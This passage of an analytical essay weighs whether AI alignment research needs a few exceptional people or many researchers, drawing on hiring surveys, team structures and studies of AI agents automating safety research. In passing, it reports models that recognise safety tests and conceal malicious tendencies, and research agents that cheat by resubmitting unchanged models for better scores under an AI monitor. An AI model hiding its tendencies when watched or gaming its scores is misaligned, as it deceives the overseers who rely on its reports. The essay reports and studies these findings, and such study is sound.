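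His own career is a counterexample, as he partly acknowledges. Before he joined, he needed a lot of reassurance from other people's approval, and he says he was lucky to meet enough outstanding people to improve his thinking. Outreach only to people who don't need such reassurance would probably have missed him.

Another contributor agreed that a few people produce most of the intellectual progress but wanted to explain the problem widely, because finding the best people in advance is expensive and error-prone. The contributor had hosted about 60 people at about eight retreats and judged that only two of them clearly understood the main alignment concepts. Inviting only those two would have required identifying them beforehand.

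A third contributor questioned whether arriving early is a sign of skill. About a dozen people who had attended the same university college between 2017 and 2020 were working full-time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at that university, most likely because they influenced one another.

### Raising human intelligence

The most extreme response to a shortage of exceptional people is to create more of them. Yudkowsky has advocated an international halt to developing more capable AI, together with research on raising human intelligence, so that smarter people could attempt alignment later. Supporters discuss methods such as selecting embryos by their genes, editing genes and connecting brains to computers.

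The statistical argument is that shifting the average of a bell curve changes the share of people at its extremes much more than the share near the middle. On the usual IQ scale, about one person in 740 scores above 145. In a group whose average was 15 points higher, one in 44 would. Existing methods fall far short of a 15-point gain. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would add about 2.5 points on average, which would multiply the share of people above 145 by only 1.7. The halt would also have to last more than twenty years for the children to become researchers. Methods that worked on adults would be faster but are far more speculative.

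Yudkowsky's doubts about hiring geniuses also weaken the case for the proposal. If most geniuses lack the ability that alignment requires, raising intelligence might only produce more geniuses who lack it. A supporter could reply that a rare combination of traits becomes more common when one of the traits does. But if the same bell curve applied to all eight billion people, more than ten million would already score above 145, and hardly any of those work on alignment. Unless the problem requires people far more unusual than that, recruiting a thousand of them would be much quicker than raising a new generation.

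### Who made the advances so far

The most direct evidence for the claim would be a record showing that a few people had made most of the advances in alignment. Nobody seems to have compiled one, and the two sides would disagree about what to include. Yudkowsky thinks the field has made almost no real progress. If he is right, the record would contain too few advances to show whether progress depends on a few people, because nearly everyone has failed, including most of those he would consider exceptional.

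The researcher who wrote about heavy-tailed impact named eleven people as the founders of AI safety before about 2015, and said that a surprising number of his most insightful conversations were still with the field's earliest members. He warned that his list relied on gossip and intuition. The founders' prominence is also weak evidence about today's field, because a few people are bound to do most of the work when only a few dozen work on a subject, and people who join later cannot become founders.

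Well-known papers give mixed evidence. Three people wrote ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Six wrote the 2017 paper on teaching AI systems complex behaviour from human judgements of which of two attempts was better, and twenty wrote the 2022 paper in which OpenAI used a similar method to make language models follow instructions. Christiano co-wrote all three, as one would expect if a few people contribute repeatedly. But the increase from six authors to twenty suggests that turning the idea into a working system took many more people than having it, and author lists don't show which authors were essential.

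Simultaneous discoveries help show whether any researcher was irreplaceable. In the autumn of 2023, a team at Anthropic and a smaller group of outside researchers published very similar work within weeks of each other. Both used a sparse autoencoder, a technique for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. If either group had not done the work, the field would still have had the basic result at almost the same time. A useful record of alignment advances would therefore list near-simultaneous discoveries as well as who came first.

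## The case that empirical safety work needs many researchers and engineers

Two groups could reach the same result with sparse autoencoders in 2023 because both had language models to experiment on. A few years earlier, most alignment researchers could only reason about systems nobody had built. People who want a larger field argue that progress now depends on building, running and repeating experiments, and that many people can share this work.

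### From predictions to experiments

Andy Jones made an early version of the argument in 2021, the year after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that was surprisingly good at a wide range of tasks. He argued that GPT-3 might already have some of the problems that dangerous systems would have, though he did not think it threatened humanity, and that solving them in GPT-3 might help with later systems. Researchers who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could now test their ideas.

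These experiments needed custom software that could run to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had worked on anything that large. Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that people at several other organisations had told him the same. He also thought that research and engineering were merging. Researchers used to write a rough prototype and hand it to engineers, but with large models even the prototype took serious engineering. One of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs communicate, and some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models learn.

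Jones was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But an employer's willingness to pay for more engineers is fair evidence that it has more experiments than people to run them.

In the 2023 post that called the number of alignment researchers alarmingly low, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a much larger expansion, with an effort comparable to the moon landing. He considered alignment a machine-learning problem and pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks. Like Christiano, he thought the field's slow progress was weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because the effort so far would not have been enough even to build GPT-4.

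Aschenbrenner counted about seven people on the OpenAI team that worked on aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. The field has grown a lot since then. Researchers can look for manipulation or concealed aims in models that the public already uses. Companies have also released some of their research tools, so outsiders can run similar experiments on openly available models.

### One project, task by task

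A project by 16 people at Anthropic shows how this work divides. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to read some of what a model is processing but has not put into its output. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the change in those numbers that would make the model more likely to output the word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Researchers can use these results to translate the activity in the middle of a model into a short list of words. In some safety tests, the list included "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the team suppressed these representations, the model sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that it had concealed.

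The paper lists who did what. It gives no dates, but the order of the tasks follows largely from what each one required.

| Task | Who did it | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the method and its link to theories of consciousness | Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey | First |
| Building the first working version | Mateusz Piotrowski and Gurnee | After the idea |
| Early experiments to see what the method could reveal | Gurnee and Lindsey, on separate questions | After the first version |
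| Nine strands of experiments and analysis | Shared among the team | Mostly side by side, after the early experiments |
| Training other interpretability tools for use in the experiments | Ben Thompson and David Abrahams | Any time before the experiments that used them |
| Faster computation and interactive displays | Piotrowski, Adam Pearce and Gurnee | Alongside the experiments |
| Drafting the paper | Lindsey, Gurnee and Nicholas Sofroniew led | As results came in |
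| Supervision | Lindsey | Throughout |

The nine strands were the easiest part of the work to divide among people. One person can audit a model for hidden aims while another compares the method with older ones. Six of the 16 authors had no listed role outside these strands. At least one strand had to wait for others because it tested an idea that came from their results. For that strand, the team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and found that its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted.

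Most of the judgement about what to investigate came from three people. Gurnee and Lindsey had the original idea and ran the early experiments, and Lindsey and Sofroniew proposed the experiments that tested its link to a theory of consciousness. Someone who thinks progress depends on a few exceptional researchers would expect this. But on their own, the three would have needed much longer to test the idea so thoroughly.

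Suppose that the idea, the first version and the early experiments took two people three months, and that each of the nine strands would take one person two months. The original pair would need another nine months to finish the strands, making a year in total. With nine people on the strands, the whole project would take five months. A tenth person would save no time unless someone could divide a strand further, and even then, by Amdahl's law, the project could not take less than the initial three months.

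This is only one project, and a list of contributors does not show who else could have done the same work. The team also relied on people not listed as authors, including the company's training and inference teams and more than twenty outside researchers who commented on drafts.

An earlier Anthropic project, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had 27 authors, including Andy Jones. The team used one shared tool to trace the steps by which a model arrives at a response, and applied it in ten case studies on subjects such as rhyme, arithmetic and the refusal of harmful requests. With the tool in place, a trained person could usually understand the overall picture for one response within an hour or two, though checking it could take longer. The tool gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To understand 100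 responses, researchers would therefore have to examine about 400, which would take one person 15 working weeks at an hour and a half each. Fifteen trained people could do it in one week. (Language models can now take over one of the slow manual steps, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, showed.)

### Whom organisations wanted to hire in 2024

MATS has twice asked people in the field whom they want to hire. For the first study, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations. (The name yams is a pseudonym, and Carson Jones is not the Andy Jones who wrote about engineers.)

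"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" divides researchers into three types. Connectors create new research agendas by linking theory with experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive.

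| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

University researchers also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. The entry for independent research is an inference from funders, who said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

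The companies wanted Iterators because they had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions not yet turned into experiments. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea, so their founders seldom want a second Connector. As organisations approached about 20 staff, they strongly needed people who could manage projects and colleagues. Several wanted a manager with good research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. But they had noticed that people with strong taste and vision were often worse at compromise, so they prioritised candidates who could work well with others.

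Iterators are also easier to find and train. yams and colleagues thought inexperienced ones could contribute to a team with many experiments to run, and that employers could recognise them from their papers, code and programming tests. A capable outsider might need six months or more of extra training. Inexperienced Connectors tended to contribute little, though experienced ones could change the whole field. Most interviewees thought recognising a promising Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

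Discussing the results, one of the study's authors said that many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. About four fifths of these recruits would be Iterators, which supports the case that the field needs many people. But the same author thought that a team of seven, with five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector, would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. If that is right, the mix of roles can matter more than the number of people.

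A reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built around its founder's idea has no vacancy for someone with a different idea, even if the field badly needs new ones. The study therefore shows whom existing organisations wanted to hire, which may differ from what would help the field most. It also summarises the interviews as a consensus without saying how many of the 31 people held each view.

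### What had changed by late 2025

For the second study, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviewees worked on technical safety, and fewer on policy.

Jones wrote in 2021 that great engineers were the scarce resource. By late 2025, many technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. They had talented junior applicants and sometimes the money to pay them, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. They therefore became extremely selective, usually hiring experienced researchers who could work almost without supervision from the start. Some large organisations had room for more staff, but internal rules on headcount prevented them from hiring.

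Hiring mistakes do more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a respected colleague, than to qualifications, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since every professor seems to call their students brilliant. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that references from leading researchers are one reason for his alumni's success. He also considers it a "no-brainer" for Americans who want a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they can meet these researchers. An equally able researcher who cannot move there is more likely to go unnoticed.

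The largest AI companies had also separated two jobs that Jones had seen merging. Safety researchers test new ideas, while other staff build them into products. The product work is difficult because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill the product jobs with engineers who already know their systems. Outsiders therefore can't easily get this experience, and graduates of training programmes mostly compete for the research jobs.

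Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. These organisations have made few public forecasts of this kind, and the 2024 interviewees did not agree on what the field would need later. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, the interviewer said nobody had formally checked. His impression was that its three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting.

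### How unequal engineers are

People who argue that the field needs many researchers and engineers often set a high bar for them. Jones asked for great engineers, by which he meant people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. Aschenbrenner wanted the world's best machine-learning researchers. As examples of Iterators, yams and colleagues name some of the best-known people in interpretability, including Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. They also warn that many software developers would be overwhelmed by a large AI company's code.

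Engineering output may therefore be heavy-tailed too. The most famous evidence is a 1968 study by Harold Sackman and colleagues, in which the slowest of twelve experienced programmers took up to 28 times as long as the fastest on the same task. But Lutz Prechelt later showed that this figure was misleading, partly because it compared people working under different conditions. Timing people on a small task also doesn't measure an engineer's effect on colleagues. A tool that saves each of 50 researchers an hour a day saves the work of about six people, but with only five researchers it would save less than one person's work.

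An exceptional engineer is therefore worth more in a larger team, so it is odd to treat exceptional engineers and headcount as alternatives. In the discussion of the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard problems. Those engineers were valuable because researchers were waiting to use what they built.

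Many people can also meet Jones's standard. Thousands have contributed code to PyTorch, though not all of their contributions were substantial. The standard would rule out most programmers but still leave enough candidates for a field many times its present size, if some of them wanted to join.

### How fast a field can train its own mentors

Mentoring is a tighter limit. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about three times as many as work in the dedicated technical field. One researcher who worked on the 2024 study estimated that each new manager allows an organisation to hire five to ten more Iterators. At that rate, hiring 2,000 graduates would take another 200 to 400 managers.

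The field can train more mentors, but this takes time. Suppose that each mentor supervises four people for four years, and that one of the four then becomes a mentor. The number of mentors doubles every four years, growing about 19% a year, which is close to the actual growth of the technical field. If two of the four became mentors, the number would triple every four years, growing about 32% a year. Doubling the budget for junior salaries would make no difference, because no one would have time to supervise the extra recruits. Under these assumptions, a programme that turns good researchers into good supervisors would grow the field more than one that finds more beginners.

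This shortage of supervisors can make the field look as though it needs only exceptional people. An employer who can't supervise anyone will reject a newcomer who would have done good work with two hours of guidance a week, so the rejection is weak evidence about how much the newcomer could have contributed. But until organisations find more supervisors, it is sensible for them not to hire less independent people.

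Managers don't need to be outstanding researchers, so this shortage may be easier to solve than the shortage of Connectors. Kidd calls training Amplifiers the field's low-hanging fruit. Research managers can take over meetings, planning and career advice, leaving senior researchers to discuss research. The 2025 interviewees also wanted better ways to identify people who can work independently, and found that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish them from people who do well only under close supervision. Some asked for longer trials, while others preferred four-week trials that would let them see four or five times as many people.

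### Whether more experiments answer the right question

A hundred well-run experiments on the wrong question may achieve less than one good argument about which question to ask. Wentworth makes this complaint about the field's choice of easy problems, and some supporters of experiments share it. Aschenbrenner compared interpretability work to trying to secure a nuclear reactor that is about to be switched on by doing basic research in particle physics. He was most excited by research in which people first reason about which methods might work on systems more capable than humans, then test those methods on existing models. Many people can share the testing, but choosing which methods to test takes judgement.

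The method developed by Gurnee and colleagues has limits of this kind. It recognises only concepts that have a name in the model's vocabulary, usually a single word or part of one, although the team has begun to extend it to phrases. They also found that models do well-practised tasks without using the representations the method reads, so it might miss a harmful habit that training had made automatic. They do not claim that reading these representations is enough to catch every dangerous plan. More people could measure how often the method misses something in today's models, but they could not yet test it on the far more capable future systems that worry Yudkowsky most.

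Defenders of a larger field can reply that there are already more questions about present models than the field can answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a single model and left open whether others work in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models and do not know whether small ones have the same structure. Looking for ten kinds of failure in twelve models means 120 investigations, and every new model adds ten. Even a brilliant study of one model does not show whether another has the same fault, so a competent researcher who checks the second model still adds something new.

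Much of this checking can happen outside the companies. Lin and Chanin announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* (10 July 2026) that the new method was available for 12 models, including open ones from Google and Meta. The tracing tool from 2025 takes more computing power, but Anthropic estimated that preparing it would take about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. A university group could afford the first and perhaps the second.

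Newcomers have also helped build the tools. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led development of the public version of its tracing method, together with an outside group, Decode Research. Good supervision and a clear task seem to have let people at the start of their careers produce something the rest of the field could use. They were highly selected, though, so their success does not show that anyone could have done it.

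### Replication

Other people also need to check surprising results, which they can do without having had the original idea. Suppose that half of such results are true, and that a careful repetition succeeds for 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. One successful repetition then raises the chance that a result is true from 50% to 90%. Without these checks, other researchers might spend years building on a mistake.

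Several groups have tested the tracing method from 2025. The interpretability site Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, though Anthropic staff took part, so the check was not fully independent. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Testing a method against a known answer is a good way to find out whether it works, and this requires care more than originality.

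Expert criticism can add something that repeating an experiment does not. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that one should expect language models to have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and that being able to read it would matter a great deal. But it cautions that this memory may not have all the properties Gurnee and colleagues attribute to it. Raising that kind of doubt requires knowing the field well, so checking results takes experienced critics as well as people who can rerun code.

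### Many attempts in different directions

The last reason to have many researchers is that nobody knows which research direction will succeed. A field with 600 researchers could put 120 people on each of five directions or ten on each of 60. If each of the five large efforts had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 23% of the time. If each of the 60 small efforts had only an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed 45% of the time. Spreading out isn't worthwhile if a small group has almost no chance, for example because the work needs a large shared tool before anyone can start.

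Hiring more Iterators does not by itself produce this variety, because they mostly work on existing agendas, and the funders interviewed in 2024 wanted applicants to concentrate on a few of those. One reader of that study expected the value of each extra person to fall once about 100 people were working on interpretability. The author who replied thought that each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money, and that returns might not fall until the number was far larger. Nobody has measured when returns start to fall. Even if the author is right, filling existing agendas provides coverage and replication but does not protect the field if all of those agendas are mistaken.

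To try more research directions, the field also needs more people who can start them. In its second study, MATS reports that organisations want Iterators now, but suggests that training people to set new agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones. People who can set agendas are hard to recognise early and take years to develop, so a programme to train more of them will probably have to support many who never produce a successful agenda.

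## What changes when AI agents do the routine research work

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running it and reacting to the results, can now do many of the experiments that employers hire Iterators to run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this appeals to alignment researchers because the field has far too few people to pursue all its promising directions. Agents let the field do more of this work without hiring. If a laboratory can cheaply run a thousand agents, one more person who runs experiments adds little, and people become valuable for whatever the agents do badly.

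Agents may be good at one part of research and bad at another. If they can only write code and run experiments, people will still have to choose the questions, decide when to abandon an approach, and work out whether results are true and what they imply. Choosing questions and approaches may favour a few exceptional researchers, while checking results may favour many competent ones.

### Alignment problems that come with a score

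Some of the best evidence on execution comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner published through Anthropic in August 2026. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours were agreeing with users' false beliefs, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving people, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a goal, and concealing uncertainty.

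Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For each benchmark (a standard test), the score was

(s − b)/(1 − b),

where b is the model's result before training, s is its result afterwards, and 1 is perfect. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so closing 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 40% on the other counts as 60%, but 90% and nothing counts as zero. The rules disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents also could not train on test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

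According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the computing power for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

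Anthropic warns that the comparison is not direct, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have fixed some of these ideas. The agents also had about 150 attempts per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of three percentage points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was.

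On deception, the agents' lead over a typical researcher was much larger than their lead over the best one. Six researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, and the agents' methods closed 85%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly 65% to 70%. If each person made one proposal, the best one accounted for more than half of the six researchers' combined total. Six people are too few to establish a heavy tail, and according to the study they may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

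Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already made the most important choices by deciding which failures to study and building the benchmarks. The agents also relied heavily on published work. When the failure was agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. A second version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence better.

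### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that had no benchmark to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

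The agents did all of the research engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

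The agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. Their starting hypotheses were similar to the researchers' own, so a shortage of ideas was not the main reason they failed. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both used less than half of their model-use budget.

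The agents also responded badly to criticism. Across fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the research design. This may be only weak evidence that AI can already check research better than it can do it, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

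Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so their results may soon be out of date. Still, the contrast with the Anthropic study is informative because both used Opus 4.8, which did well when people had supplied a reliable score and badly when it had to judge its own progress.

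### How much research Anthropic's agents do

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude works fully autonomously.

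IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and agents had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so the model was judging its own contribution. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let someone else check the results.

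Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure agents' share of the work, which may differ from their share of the value. Agents could lead 95 tasks in a project while a person makes five decisions, and the project's value could still depend almost entirely on those decisions. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which is not about safety.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. If the agents were divided in the same way, about 3,600 were doing safety work, roughly five times the number of people in the dedicated technical safety field. This comparison is rough because an agent is not equivalent to a full-time researcher. Raj's *AI is now building AI* also notes Anthropic's caution that safety research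 can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

### A few people directing many agents

If agents take over execution but not the choice of questions, a few people with good research taste could direct an enormous amount of work. The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly expected a shift in this direction. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, gives an economic model of it. A laboratory's output is

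C^(1−β) × X^β,

where C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of execution, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly output responds to execution. As AI takes over tasks at a lower cost, the laboratory can afford to do more work, but people do a smaller share of it.

The table shows the model's results for Fourie's benchmark values, in which β is 0.6 and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would cost. All amounts are multiples of what the laboratory would have without AI.

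| Share of execution tasks done by AI | Total execution | Staff other than the leader | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

Teams grow as AI takes over more of the tasks, up to about 93%, and then shrink until the leader works alone with her agents. A small amount of automation is therefore a reason to hire more people.

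Automation makes good judgement much more valuable in this model. When a laboratory chooses its best size, its output is proportional to its leader's judgement, C, so a leader with twice the judgement produces twice as much at every level of automation. With 90% automation, her advantage is worth twelve times as much as without AI, which could justify paying her far more. But two leaders with half her judgement still match her output, so this result does not support the strong version of the claim. The model leaves out problems that only an exceptional leader would recognise, so it cannot show whether such problems exist.

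Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on the size of research teams through 2025. It was probably too early to see one, because social scientists' use of coding agents surged only that December, according to a survey. He predicts that teams in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where nearly all execution can be automated, will stop growing around 2027 or 2028. These dates assume that researchers eventually adopt AI for almost everything it can do.

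A more direct test would be to give twenty alignment researchers the same agents and budget, let each choose several questions, and have experts grade the results without knowing who directed them. If the same few people did far better each time, that would support having a few people direct many agents. Anthropic's comparison of human and agent starting ideas is evidence against this approach, but only for problems with a benchmark.

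### Agents that acquire research taste

Agents may also learn to choose good questions. gentic.news, discussing a June 2026 report by Anthropic, writes that a model's choice of the next research step beat a person's 64% of the time. This suggests that agents can partly learn research taste, though choosing the next step is a smaller judgement than choosing the project, and Kirgis and colleagues found agents especially bad at noticing that a whole approach had failed.

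If agents acquired excellent research taste, differences between human researchers would matter much less, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies of its best agent but cannot copy its best scientist. The case for hiring more people would also weaken, since agents could supply plenty of good questions and the labour to pursue them.

Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment in 2025 that helps estimate how much such agents would add. They imagined an AI company with the same total computing power as a normal one, but much less time and fewer staff, all of median ability. They argued that anyone who expects this company to progress much more slowly than a normal one should also expect a company with many fast, excellent automated researchers to progress much faster. Someone who accepts the first expectation but not the second needs a reason why extra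 labour would stop helping at about the level companies have now.

Suppose that losing a random half of its staff would slow a company by 10%, while replacing its best tenth with median researchers would slow it by 40%. Thousands of median agents would then probably add less than a smaller number of excellent ones. Someone who expects the reverse should expect the median agents to be more useful. This thought experiment makes a person's intuitions consistent but does not show that they are right. It also concerns progress in making AI more capable, which is easier to measure than progress in alignment.

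Copies of one agent may also share its blind spots, as Epoch AI's very good researchers did when they all learned from the same experiments. A thousand agents may therefore provide much less variety than a thousand people. Chen and colleagues got agents to propose more unusual methods by rejecting familiar ones. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate audit one did much better and another did worse.

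A series of results like Kirgis and colleagues' in which the original authors accepted the papers would be evidence that agents had acquired taste. The evidence would be stronger if agents had also chosen the questions, and if experts who did not know who had chosen each question rated the agents' questions as highly as those of leading researchers.

### Checking as the bottleneck

As agents produce more work, there is more to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls an example of Amdahl's law. For example, if writing code took 80% of the time and reviewing it 20%, and agents made the writing ten times as fast, review would take 71%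 of the new total time. Doubling the number of reviewers would then shorten the whole process by about a third.

Fourie's model also implies a larger field if people still have to do the checking. If people always had to do 10% of the tasks, a laboratory would end up with about six times as many staff as it had without AI, because it would be doing 64 times as much work. With his benchmark values, teams never shrink if people must do more than about 7% of the tasks. This assumes that the laboratory can fund and recruit the staff it needs.

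How much agents' work needs to be checked depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks tasks where a number should go up, as in Anthropic's experiment, are the easiest to evaluate. Much empirical alignment research is harder to evaluate but resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual alignment research is the hardest to evaluate, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. He hopes agents can do a great deal of empirical work on better ways to evaluate research, which would make it safer to automate conceptual research.

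Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by the process that produced it. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may have less reason to think so of an agent. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but an AI monitor had to read every attempt to find the cheating.

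Adding checkers may not be enough for the hardest work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. If half of all errors were ones no checker could recognise, even a hundred checkers would catch at most the other half.

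Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine many results into one judgement that a system is safe. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrongly reassuring. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong rises to at least 5%. Agents with the same training are more likely to make the same mistake, so reading each study carefully would not be enough. Someone would have to notice the shared assumption, which may take the kind of unusual insight that Yudkowsky and Wentworth emphasise.

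Researchers could test whether checking agents' work requires exceptional reviewers by planting errors in agent-written studies and comparing what different groups of reviewers find. If ten competent reviewers found as many errors as one leading expert, a field with abundant AI labour would have good reason to train many more people. If only the expert found the most serious errors, adding competent reviewers would do little to make the agents' work trustworthy. The results may well differ between programming mistakes and bad arguments about what an experiment shows.
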